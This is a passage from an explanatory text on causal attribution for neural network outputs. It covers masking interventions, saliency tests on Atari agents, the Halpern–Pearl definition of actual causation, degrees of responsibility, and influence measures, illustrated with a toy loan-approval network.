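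- Sridhar and colleagues leave the network alone and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that the prediction for a masked input matches the prediction for the clean one. The correction is cheap and often did as well as retraining. But it also aims for the original label when the mask has covered the decisive evidence, and the scores describe the corrected model, which may not be the one in use.

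### Filling the gap with plausible content

Another remedy is to replace the patch with plausible content. A generative model trained to produce realistic images paints over an object with the background that might have been behind it. The result looks more like the training data, so a change in the output is less likely to be caused by the mask. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this requires a second model, which must be validated. If the generative model repaints a tumour because the surrounding tissue suggests one, the output will not change, and the tumour will appear irrelevant.

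Correlated features create a deeper difficulty. In the yes-or-no version of the loan network, income changes the decision only between applicants (0,0,1) and (0,1,1). The second applicant does not occur in the pool where everyone with a high income has a guarantor and nobody else does. A model that fills in only plausible incomes would never produce this applicant, so income would look irrelevant to the network's decisions.

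Replacing a feature with plausible content suits questions about how the network behaves on inputs like those it already receives. An auditor who wants to know what the network could do also needs to test unfamiliar combinations of features. Whether the features influence one another outside the network is a separate question.

### Pixels and game objects

Overwriting pixels is a clean intervention on those pixels, but people usually want to know about what they depict. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined this mismatch in programs trained to play Atari video games. In these games, a hidden state records where each object is, the software draws the screen from that state, and the network chooses a move based on the screen. Saliency methods blur or mask parts of the screen without changing the hidden state, which can produce images that the game could never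 draw.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of intervention. A distortion changes pixels but no object in the game. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the game's state but keeps the concept under study, for example by mirroring the whole scene. A "fat-hand" intervention accidentally changes other relevant things too, like a clumsy hand that presses two keys. This kind of intervention violates Woodward's condition that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable being tested.

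Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental support. The researchers then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game's state directly:

- In Breakout, players knock out bricks with a ball, and saliency maps highlighted the "tunnel" left by missing bricks. This suggested that the agent aims at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became more salient on the right and less salient on the left. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.
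- In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was highly salient. Resetting or randomising it made the agent play worse, so the display did influence behaviour. But the saliency maps looked much the same whether play suffered or not.
- Also in Amidar, enemies seemed more salient when they were close to the player. Moving them nearer or further away had almost no effect on their saliency.

The researchers conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their evidence comes from two games and one type of agent. The Breakout test is weaker than the Amidar score test because it measured how saliency changed rather than where the agent moved the paddle. It discredits the map as evidence that the agent aims, but the agent may still aim.

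### Whether attention weights can be set surgically

A similar dispute concerns variables inside the network. In many language models, an attention layer assigns a weight to each token (a word or piece of a word) and combines the tokens' internal representations in those proportions. Researchers often took a large weight as a sign that the token had mattered. Two studies from 2019 tested this by overwriting the weights. Jain and Wallace (a different Jain) found very different weights that gave the same output, and Serrano and Smith could sometimes set more than 90% of the weights to zero without affecting performance.

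Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, argue that such experiments cannot support any causal conclusions. On their reading of Woodward, an intervention is surgical only if every other relevant variable stays fixed. Attention weights depend on earlier layers, so they cannot be separated from the rest of the network. Grimsley and colleagues infer that attention weights can never provide a causal explanation and recommend non-causal explanations instead.

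This conclusion seems too strong. Testing for a direct cause requires holding every other variable fixed, but Woodward's conditions on an intervention allow variables on the path to the outcome to change, as the bacterium did in the drug trial. An engineer who overwrites the attention weights cuts them off from the earlier layers, leaves those layers as they were, and lets the later ones respond. This intervention is surgical for the weights as a group, but a single weight is harder to isolate because the weights normally add up to 1, so raising one means lowering others.

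Wiegreffe and Pinter, in a reply that Grimsley and colleagues discuss, raise a better objection. Some of the tasks were so easy that equal weights for every word worked just as well. In the harder tasks, when they required the alternative weights to come from a model trained together with those weights, they could change the weights much less without changing the output. The original experiments may therefore have had the same problem as the black squares, because they may have used combinations of weights and representations that the trained network never produces. Attention weights are also a poor substitute for input features. In a late attention layer, a word's representation may already contain information from neighbouring words, so setting its weight to zero is not the same as removing the word.

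### Changing a property by degrees

For images, an alternative to masking is to change a meaningful property, such as the colour of a dog's fur, and leave everything else alone. Penzel and Denzler do this in small steps in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (WACV 2026). They use an image-editing model that follows written instructions such as "change the fur color to black". The guidance scale setting controls how strongly the instruction affects the result, and raising it from about 1 to 15 produces a series of pictures with gradually darker fur. They also blend coloured patches into medical photographs and take pictures of toy animals on a turntable.

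Let F(I_x) be the network's output for the picture at step x, and let n be the number of steps. The score, called the expected property gradient magnitude, is

(1/n) Σ |∇_x F(I_x)|,

where ∇_x F(I_x) is the slope of the output at step x, estimated from neighbouring pictures. A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. Taking absolute values prevents rises and falls from cancelling. An age classifier, for example, might give a higher age as brown hair turns grey and a lower one as it becomes platinum blond, and a comparison of the first and last pictures alone would miss both changes.

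Random fluctuations can also produce steep slopes, so Penzel and Denzler shuffle the order of the outputs 10,000 times and recompute the score each time. They treat the effect as systematic if the original score differs from the shuffled scores at the 0.01 significance level.

The first experiment used three classifiers of cats and dogs. One was trained on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. As a light dog's fur was darkened, both biased classifiers changed their prediction and the ordinary one did not. The scores for this picture were close together, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased classifiers and 0.0099 for the ordinary one. The difference was clearer over all the test pictures of dark cats, with scores of 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased classifiers and 0.0015 for the ordinary one. Darkening the background had a statistically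 significant effect on all three classifiers, but the scores were between 0.00006 and 0.0006 and no prediction changed. A significant effect here is therefore systematic but may be too small to matter.

In the second experiment, Penzel and Denzler used skin lesion data with a known flaw, which is that coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles. They trained classifiers with and without this flaw, then added patches to pictures of melanoma. For ResNet18, the score was 0.00531 with the flawed data and 0.00061 with the clean data. The network trained on the flawed data began to label melanomas as harmless when patches were added.

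Penzel and Denzler also tested how well various scores predict whether an intervention changes a classifier's decision. For the two biased cat-and-dog classifiers, their own score was right in 84% and 82% of cases, while the best of six standard attribution methods reached 68% and 67%. The comparison favours their score because they calculate it from the network's outputs during the same intervention whose result it predicts. For the standard methods, they used differences between the attribution maps before and after the intervention.

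The approach depends on the edits doing only what the instruction says. The 2025 version of *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior* reports two pictures in which an instruction to change only the background failed. In one, the edit mostly altered the animal, and in the other it produced a different animal. The researchers switched to darkening or brightening pixels near the picture's edges, but this may also have affected some animals. They recommend inspecting every series by eye. Inspection catches gross errors, but some of the distortions Atrey and colleagues describe are too small for people to notice and still alter a network's output. Another safeguard would be to run the editing model with an instruction that should change nothing and check that the output stays the same.

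### Recording the intervention

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions. The items include the exact output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the random seeds and the method's known weaknesses. One example is for a credit model with 14 features and 1,000 reference cases from the training data. It includes a warning that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. This also matters for an intervention, because raising income while keeping the ratio fixed describes an applicant who has also taken on more debt.

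For a causal claim, the record should let another person repeat the intervention and see which contrast it tested. For applicant E it could read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network and output | Loan network, output f, with approval from 0.5 |
| Feature | Income, in units of $100,000 |
| Actual value and replacement | 0.4, replaced by 0.6 |
| Reason for the replacement | E asked how an average earner would have fared |
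| Source of the replacement | Mean income of the bank's four applicants |
| Features held fixed | No guarantor, clean record |
| Similarity to training data | To check: do the data include such incomes without a guarantor? |
| Unintended changes | None; only x2 was overwritten |
| Result | Output rises from 0.4 to 0.6; refusal becomes approval |

For an edited image, the record should also give the editing model and its version, the instruction, the guidance scale and the random seed. It should list the edits the researcher rejected and why, since someone who discards only the images that don't fit their hypothesis can make almost any property look like a cause.

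## Finding the actual causes of a single output

The but-for test identifies the guarantor as a cause in run B, and income and record as causes in run C. It identifies no cause in run A, because the approval there is overdetermined. Software that relied on this test would report that nothing on the application in run A caused the approval.

### Causes that one change at a time will miss

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that research on the inside of networks misses causes in the same way. Researchers usually test one component at a time, by overwriting its value and measuring how much the output changes. If two neurons can each push a third to the level that produces some behaviour, and the third barely responds to any further push, then overwriting either of the first two changes almost nothing, and the search misses both. The cap in the loan network has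 this effect. In run A the sum s is 2, and removing either route to approval lowers it to 1, which gives the same output.

Mueller expects redundancy to be common, since engineers can often delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, with little loss of performance. Researchers have also found backup components in language models that take over when another component is disabled. This is preemption, in which one cause acts and stops a second from acting. According to Mueller, overwriting single components would reveal the active one and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates only partly, since full compensation would hide both.

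The evidence for simultaneous overdetermination is weaker. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found it in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. But researchers often keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold, which can exclude redundant causes with small individual effects.

The second problem Mueller raises is that A can depend on B, and B on C, without A depending on C. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked only because of the boulder and survived only because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Mueller expects the same in networks unless all influence on the output passes through one bottleneck, because a neuron usually influences the output along many paths.

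Keeping only the components that affect the final output can leave out the causes of an intermediate feature. Mueller shows this in Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. An earlier study had traced part of this ability to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but its diagram showed nothing leading to that feature. Mueller reran the method with the feature's activity as the outcome and found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

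Mueller recommends keeping some of these local links and reading each one as a claim about only its two ends. To catch redundant causes, researchers should also activate inactive components and intervene on sets of components. Testing every set is impossible in a large network, so Mueller suggests a greedy search, which picks one component at a time, building on the earlier choices.

These remedies can miss causes in the loan network. Adding a guarantor to the application (0,0,0) brings approval, so activation identifies the guarantor as a cause. It misses high income and a clean record because adding either one alone changes nothing. A greedy search that starts from run A and removes features faces a three-way tie at its first step. If it removes the guarantor first, income and record both become decisive. If it removes income first, only the guarantor becomes decisive, and the search misses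 the record. A complete answer requires a definition that covers sets of features.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published such a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it again. In the modified version, a set of variables X with values x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

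- AC1: X had the values x, and the outcome occurred.
- AC2: There is another setting x′ of X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at its actual values removes the outcome.
- AC3: No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

If X is a single variable and W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is an actual cause. AC3 excludes unnecessary variables from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

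In run A, every feature is 1 and the outcome is approval, which takes care of AC1. For AC2, each set of features has only one setting in which all its members differ from their actual values:

| Features changed to 0 | Resulting input | Output | Actual cause of A's approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | (0,1,1) | 1 | No, fails AC2 |
| Income | (1,0,1) | 1 | No, fails AC2 |
| Record | (1,1,0) | 1 | No, fails AC2 |
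| Guarantor and income | (0,0,1) | 0 | Yes |
| Guarantor and record | (0,1,0) | 0 | Yes |
| Income and record | (1,0,0) | 1 | No, fails AC2 |
| All three | (0,0,0) | 0 | No, fails AC3 |

The actual causes are therefore {x1, x2} and {x1, x3}. Halpern calls the members of such a set "parts of a cause" and notes that people often mean these parts when they talk about causes in everyday speech. All three features are parts of a cause of A's approval. The same procedure finds the combinations of features that an applicant seeking advice would need, such as income and record together for the applicant (0,0,0).

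The older versions allowed W to take values other than its actual ones, much like Woodward's redundancy range. Each feature in run A then counts as a cause by itself. This may sound more natural, but the older versions also counted some things as causes that were not. In a counterexample from 2003, a prisoner dies if one person loads a gun and a second person fires it, or if a third person loads and fires another gun. The loan network follows the same rule. The first person loads, the second does not fire, and the third does. The 2001 definition made the loading of the unfired gun a cause of death, because it considered a case in which the second person fires and the third does not. In the loan network, the corresponding applicant is (1,1,0), and the definition would credit the approval partly to a high income that is useless without a clean record. The 2005 version corrected this error,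 but critics found other counterexamples. Under the modified version, only the third person's shot is a cause.

The freedom allowed by the older definitions also makes what counts as a cause depend on which alternatives were possible. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, the second company is not a cause if the first could have dumped only 0 or 100 kilograms, but it is a cause if the first could also have dumped 50. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause in both cases. Halpern grants that the right answer is unclear here and doesn't try to prove that any definition is correct.

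### The choice of hidden variables

Verdicts under the modified definition depend on which variables the model includes. In the loan network, for example, the cap contains a hidden unit, t := ReLU(s − 1), and the output is f := s − t. In run A, s is 2 and t is 1. If we hold t at 1 and remove the guarantor, s falls to 1 and the output becomes 1 − 1 = 0. So with t in the model, the guarantor is an actual cause by itself. The same calculation shows that each of income and record is too.

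Halpern discusses a similar case, in which lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to start a forest fire. Together they form one cause, but each is a cause by itself if the model includes variables for how the fire started. Halpern considers this an advantage, because including such variables signals an interest in the mechanism.

That defence is less convincing for a neural network. An engineer may list hidden units because they exist, without a view on which mechanism matters. The test above also relies on a state, s = 1 with t = 1, that the intact network never produces. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock have proposed ignoring contingencies that are less normal than what actually happened, which would plausibly exclude this one. Anyone who reports an actual cause should at least state which hidden variables the model included and which of them the test held fixed.

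### Degrees of responsibility

A candidate who wins an election 11–0 owes less to each vote than one who wins 6–5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this difference by counting how many other things would have to change before a given cause became decisive. If k is the smallest such number, the cause's degree of responsibility is

1/(k + 1).

In the 6–5 election, every vote for the winner is decisive, so k = 0 and each has responsibility 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each vote has responsibility 1/6. Anything that is not a cause has responsibility 0.

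The other changes form a contingency set. For the guarantor in run A, the smallest such set is {income} or {record}, since the guarantor becomes decisive once either is bad. For both income and record, it is {guarantor}. Each set has one member, so each feature has responsibility 1/2. Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the 2001 definition, but the modified definition gives the same numbers here when the rest of a minimal cause is used as the contingency set.

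The scores are equal even though the guarantor belongs to both of run A's minimal causes, while income and record belong to one each. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the measure for this, using an example with the same structure, and proposes a score based on Shapley values that takes every responsible group into account. The responsibility score shows how close a feature came to being decisive, but it is less useful for ranking features. According to *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, computing it is also intractable in general, even when all features are yes-or-no.

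### Preemption and switches

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it if hers hadn't. Most people say that Suzy's throw caused the breakage and Billy's did not. Neither throw passes the but-for test, and the two are indistinguishable in a model that contains only the throws and the bottle.

Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, and Billy's hits if he throws and hers does not. Billy's rock does not actually hit. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would survive, so her throw is an actual cause. The bottle would still shatter without Billy's throw, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

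The same technique gives the wrong answer for switches. Suppose a switch sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights a lamp. The lamp is on whichever way the switch points, so the switch does not seem to be a cause of the light. But if we hold the inactive circuit inactive while moving the switch, the lamp goes out, so the switch satisfies AC2. Halpern discusses this problem using a railway switch between two tracks that later rejoin. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the train's arrival if one variable represents which track the train took, but it is a cause if each track has its own variable. Halpern again appeals to normality to rule out the second result.

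Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, trace the difficulty to two ideas of causation, dependence and production. Dependence means the outcome would have been different without the cause. Production means the cause brought about the outcome through a chain of intermediate events. Suzy's throw produced the breakage, but the breakage did not depend on it. The lamp's light depends on the switch only when something artificially blocks the other circuit.

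They compare their own definition with several others, including two by Sander Beckers. In 2018 Beckers and Joost Vennekens required a cause to produce the outcome, and added that the alternative must not produce it as well. This excludes the switch, because both of its positions light the lamp. It also excludes Suzy's throw, because her not throwing would have broken the bottle by way of Billy's rock. In 2021 Beckers relaxed the second requirement so that it compares the two alternatives only along the same path. Suzy's throw then passes, but so does the switch, since each of its positions uses a different circuit. A 2025 extension to models with random elements has the same problem. Lee and Bareinboim summarise the results as follows:

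| Definition | Switch | Preemption | Overdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl, all three versions | Wrong | Right | Right (in the 2015 version, only as a joint cause) |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Beckers, 2021 and 2025 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | Right | Right | Right |

Their definition requires three things of a candidate cause:

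- Dependence: Changing the candidate, together with some other variables if necessary, changes the outcome. The other variables may take any values, but they must be ones that the candidate does not itself affect in this run. No smaller part of the combined change may be enough.
- Production: Some path leads from the candidate to the outcome, and every intermediate variable on it both changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
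- Asymmetry: The candidate's alternative value would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

The switch fails the dependence condition. Moving it changes both circuits, so the test may not hold either one fixed, and the lamp stays on. Suzy's throw meets both conditions. It does not affect Billy's throw, so the test may assume that Billy did not throw, and the bottle then survives without her throw. The path from her throw runs through her rock's hit, which is also a cause. Billy's throw fails the production condition. The only intermediate variable on its path is whether his rock hits, and this does not change, because his rock did not hit and would not have hit if he had not thrown it.

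In run A, each of the three features is a cause by itself under the definition if the model includes only the inputs and output. To show this for the guarantor, we assume a low income. To show it for income or record, we assume that there is no guarantor.

The claim to have handled every standard case depends on accepting the intuitions behind those cases. One awkward result arises when Billy sees Suzy throw and decides not to throw his own rock. The simplest model of this case has the same structure as a switch, so Suzy's throw does not count as a cause of the bottle breaking. Lee and Bareinboim recover the expected verdict, that her throw is a cause, by having the outcome variable record whose rock broke the bottle.

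Their algorithm is fast when each variable depends on few others. With at most three inputs per variable, it usually took less than a second on random models of 20 variables, while finding causes under the older definitions exceeded a ten-second limit on models with more than about 12. The advantage shrinks as the number of inputs grows, a serious limitation for neural networks, where a single unit may have thousands of inputs.

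### Two networks with the same outputs

Lee and Bareinboim also show why a definition needs the intermediate variables. If the model leaves out the hits, the rule for the bottle becomes "it breaks if Suzy throws, or if she does not throw and Billy does". When Billy is ready to throw, this reduces to "it breaks if Suzy throws or does not throw", which is also the rule for the lamp. Any definition that excludes the switch as a cause must then exclude Suzy's throw too. The model has to contain either the path by which the cause acted or an outcome that records how it came about.

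This has a consequence for attribution methods that use only a network's inputs and outputs. Consider a second loan network:

g := ReLU(x2 + x3 − 1 − x1)

f := x1 + g

If there is a guarantor, g is 0 regardless of income and record. If there is none, g equals h in the original network. So the two networks give the same output for all eight configurations, but in the second a guarantor switches off the assessment of income and record.

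Applicant A has g = 0 here. If we hold g at 0 and remove the guarantor, the output drops to 0. The guarantor is now an actual cause of the approval by itself, and income and record are not part of any cause. Lee and Bareinboim's definition gives the same result, because g remains 0 when income or record changes, so neither has a productive path to the output. The guarantor corresponds to Suzy, and income and record together correspond to Billy.

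(The second network also contains Mueller's broken chain. In run C, g is 1 because there is no guarantor, and the approval depends on g. But the approval does not depend on the missing guarantor, since A, who has one, is approved as well.)

A method that uses only these eight inputs and their outputs must give A the same scores for both networks, so if it ranks the three features correctly for one network, it ranks them incorrectly for the other. The reduced model of inputs and outputs is enough for but-for causes and the all-configuration standard, because both give the same results for the two networks, but it is not enough for the single-run standard when one route may have blocked another.

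An auditor who has only the table can't tell which of the two networks is in use without looking inside it, but can average income's responsibility over both. Chockler and Halpern define the "degree of blame" as expected responsibility given what someone knows. If the auditor considers the two networks equally likely, income's degree of blame in run A is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/4.

The case of Alice, whose loan rejection SHAP attributed about equally to her gender and her bad credit, has the same structure. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* specifies that her bank checks credit only for men and rejects all other applicants. The bank therefore approves only men with good credit, and Alice meets neither condition. Gender and credit play identical roles in the input-output table, so the table supports only an even split. But Alice did not fail a credit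 check, because the bank never ran one. If that fact is held fixed, she would have received the loan had she been a man, while better credit would not have helped her.

### Sets of features that were enough

The Halpern–Pearl definition identifies causes by what would have had to be different for the output to change. For run A, this gives sets that combine the guarantor with either income or record. It seems at least as natural to say that A had two sufficient grounds for approval: the guarantor alone, and income and record together. Two other accounts give this second answer.

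Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017), in *What caused what?*, start from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. They consider a system that moves from one state to the next and compare what happened with all the states it could have been in, each given equal weight. For a single output, the strength of a candidate cause is

log₂ [P(candidate | output) / P(candidate)],

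measured in bits. It shows how much more common the candidate is among the states that lead to the output than among all states.

Five of the loan network's eight configurations lead to approval. Four of those five have a guarantor, compared with half of all configurations, so the guarantor's strength is log₂(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.68 bits. High income alone scores log₂(0.6/0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits, and high income with a clean record scores log₂(0.4/0.25) ≈ 0.68 bits. Larger sets score no higher, and a minimality rule excludes them.

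Albantakis and colleagues allow each output at most one actual cause, which is the strongest candidate and may consist of several features. In run B the actual cause is the guarantor. In run C it is income and record together, which the but-for test lists separately. In run A the guarantor ties with the pair of income and record, so strength alone does not determine which is the actual cause.

The account extends to random systems and to features with many values, which earlier definitions handled less reliably. But the score for one run depends on every other configuration, including any no applicant could have, so it mixes the single-run and all-configuration standards. The account also covers only one step at a time, and Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that applying it across several steps ignores the actual states in between. It would therefore give the same result for both loan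 networks if applied from input to output.

Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, apply a definition of explanation that Halpern published in 2016. It is relative to a set K of situations that someone considers possible. A set of feature values explains an output if:

- setting the features to those values guarantees the output in every situation in K;
- in every situation in K that has both those values and that output, at least one of the values is part of an actual cause;
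- no smaller set meets these conditions, and the values and the output occur together in at least one situation in K.

When K contains all eight configurations, A's approval has two explanations: the guarantor, and high income with a clean record. Chockler and Halpern prove that the second condition follows from the others if the features do not influence one another and the output can vary. They assume that pixels do not influence one another, although they note that real pixels may be causally connected. A later section discusses this problem.

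Their paper corrects a 2021 study by Mothilal and colleagues, which required some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause by itself in each situation. Under that rule, the guarantor would not count as an explanation, since removing it from run A changes nothing. The rule would also rule out natural explanations of images. A classifier may recognise a cat either from its ears and nose or from its tail and hind paws, but only all these parts together would count as explaining the label.

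Few sets of pixels guarantee a label in every possible image, so the definition also has a graded form with two probabilities. α is how often the second condition holds among the situations where it applies, and β is how often setting the features to those values yields the output. Suppose all eight configurations are equally likely. High income then partly explains approval with α = 2/3, because it is part of a cause in two of the three approved configurations that contain it, and β = 3/4, because setting income to high yields approval in six of the eight configurations.

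The graded form has trouble with rare events. Most brain scans show no tumour, so almost any pixel "explains" the label "no tumour" with a high β. Chockler and Halpern suggest restricting K to scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both probabilities to be very close to 1. An explanation would then have to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. The definition stays the same, but the answer depends heavily on the choice of K.

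### Estimating actual causes by sampling

All these definitions require a search over sets of variables, and the number of sets doubles with each added variable. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, published in September 2026, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues replace this search with sampling. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition requires that the outcome depend on the candidate when some set of variables is held at its actual values. Their method, probabilistic causal impact, draws such sets at random, along with sets of candidate causes and alternative values. Its score averages two results: whether the outcome persists when the candidate keeps its value, and whether it changes when the candidate takes another. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause.

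In tests on artificial models that included overdetermination and preemption, the scores agreed with the accepted verdicts in all ten checks. Exact search ran out of time at 17 variables under a one-hour limit on inexpensive hardware. Sampling scaled to between about 73 and 145 variables, and it identified the right causes 85% of the time in models with up to 89 variables. The method needed to hold variables fixed, because without this step it made the same mistake as SHAP and ranked Alice's credit above her gender.

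The graded scores can also distinguish between causes that the but-for test cannot tell apart. In a simulated epidemic, a lockdown received about twice as much responsibility as mask-wearing. For a property valuation model trained on millions of examples, SHAP assigned most of the attribution to a few variables near the end of the causal chain, while the new method spread it over the variables that influenced them.

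Sampling can miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed, and in the worst case finding it takes as much work as an exact search. In the scaling tests, small sets of fixed variables were usually enough, which limited the computation. The user chooses how often to draw each set and each alternative value, and these choices affect the scores. Two people can therefore get different degrees of responsibility for the same run of the same network without either making a mistake, so published scores should be reported with the sampling distributions used.

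## Measuring a feature's effect across all input configurations

The all-configuration standard depends only on a network's inputs and outputs, so it avoids the contingencies, preemption and hidden variables that complicate the search for actual causes. An analyst applies it by changing one feature while holding the others fixed, and repeating this for every setting of the other features. Each time, the analyst records whether the output changed and in which direction.

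For each feature in the loan network, the other two features have four possible settings. The table shows how the output changes in each setting when the feature goes from 0 to 1. Each setting lists the other two features in numerical order.

| Feature changed | Others (0,0) | Others (0,1) | Others (1,0) | Others (1,1) | Ever matters? | How often | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
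| Guarantor x1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| High income x2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Clean record x3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A feature is a total cause if it ever matters. Mathematicians call the frequency with which it matters its influence. The average change also takes the direction of each change into account. *Proving the optimality of the product construction for the intersection--union problem* (2026) notes that influence equals the average change for an increasing function, one whose output never falls when a feature rises from 0 to 1. The loan network is increasing, since nobody loses a loan by gaining a guarantor, a high income or a clean record. The last two columns can differ for the many networks that are not increasing.

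Datta, Datta and colleagues (2015), in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, give a reason to count changes instead of adding up signed ones. They start with three plausible requirements: a feature that never changes the outcome should score 0, the score should not depend on how features or their values are labeled, and the scores for two classifiers should add up when the classifiers' outputs do. Together, these requirements force every score to be 0. If a classifier approves exactly one configuration, a given feature must have the same score c whichever configuration that is, because labels don't matter. A classifier that approves two configurations differing only in that feature is the sum of two such classifiers, so the feature's score is 2c. But the feature makes no difference to the outcome there, so its score must be 0, which means c is 0. Every yes-or-no classifier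 is a sum of these one-configuration classifiers, so all of its scores are 0 too.

Datta and colleagues therefore weaken the adding-up requirement. They prove that the only measure left, apart from a constant factor, is the number of times changing the feature changes the classification. For yes-or-no features and a complete table, this is the Banzhaf index, an old measure of voting power.

Their measure uses a set of recorded decisions and counts a change to a feature only when the configurations before and after the change are both in the data. In the bank's pool from the first section, where guarantor and high income always go together, no two applicants differ only in guarantor or only in income, and a clean record doesn't change the decision for any applicant. All three features therefore score 0, although the network approves half the pool and refuses the other half. Anyone who can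 run the network should also run it on the missing configurations and include those decisions.

### Effects that cancel

Consider a network that flags an application form if exactly one of two boxes is ticked:

f = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2 ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1).

In the function x1 XOR x2, changing x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is 0 and lowers it by 1 if x2 is 1. The feature x1 affects the output in every configuration, so its influence is 1, but the average change it causes is 0.

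Is x1 a total cause here? Woodward's definition requires that some intervention on x1 change the output or the probabilities of its values. If x2 is as random as a fair coin toss, then

P(f = 1 | do(x1 = 0)) = P(f = 1 | do(x1 = 1)) = 1/2,

and no intervention on x1 alone changes the probability of a flag. On this reading x1 is not a total cause. It is still a direct cause, because the output depends on x1 once x2 is fixed at either value.

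If x2 is 1 with probability p, the two probabilities are p and 1 − p, so that verdict holds only when p is exactly 1/2. A change in the applicants could therefore make x1 a total cause without any change to the network. The definition used here requires the output to change in at least one configuration, which makes x1 a total cause for every p. This definition is better for an audit. If x1 were the applicant's sex, changing it would reverse every decision, but with p at 1/2 an auditor who looked only at the average would clear the network. The probabilistic definition suits policy questions. For example, if p is 1/2, a bank that ticks the first box on every form, regardless of the second, will not change the share of forms flagged.

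*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) describes a cause that even testing every input configuration would miss. A firm hires a candidate unless Billy or Cindy objects. Billy rejects every religious candidate and Cindy rejects all the others, so nobody gets the job and religion never changes the outcome. Beckers still counts a religious candidate's religion as an actual cause of the rejection, because it leads Billy to object, and calls the procedure unfair. The case has the same structure as the lamp switch in the previous section, but here it seems reasonable to call religion a cause.

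### The average causal effect

Chattopadhyay and colleagues based their 2019 attribution method on the signed average. Their starting point is the interventional expectation E[f | do(x_i = a)], the mean output when feature i has the value a and the other features vary as they do in the training data. The average causal effect is then

ACE(x_i = a) = E[f | do(x_i = a)] − baseline,

where the baseline is the mean of the interventional expectation over all values of feature i, each equally likely.

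Suppose all eight configurations of the loan network are equally common. The mean output is 1 with a guarantor and 1/4 without, so the baseline is 5/8 and the effects are +3/8 and −3/8, respectively. For income, the means are 3/4 and 1/2, so the effects are +1/8 and −1/8. In the XOR network, both means are 1/2, so the effect is 0. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this result, stating that a constant expectation means no causal effect.

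One argument for averaging uses the function f = ab with a baseline of a = b = 2. Integrated gradients gives a a score of about 3.5 for the input (3, 5) and 51 for the input (3, 100), although a is 3 both times. On this argument, the difference is a bias due to the other feature. By the single-run standard it is not a bias, because raising a from 2 to 3 adds more to the output when b is larger.

Calculating the expectation directly means running the network on the whole training set again for every value a. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace this with an approximation around the average input:

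E[f | do(x_i = a)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Σ H_jk C_jk, summed over all pairs of features j and k.

Here μ is the average input with its i-th entry set to a. H_jk is the second derivative of the output with respect to features j and k at μ, and C_jk is their covariance in the data, or 0 if j or k is i. The first-derivative terms drop out because deviations from an average sum to zero. The method takes the covariances straight from the data, which is valid only if the inputs do not cause one another. A shortcut avoids computing all the second derivatives, and for a digit classifier with four hidden layers it cut the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds. The method then fits a polynomial to the results so a user can read off the effect of any value of feature i.

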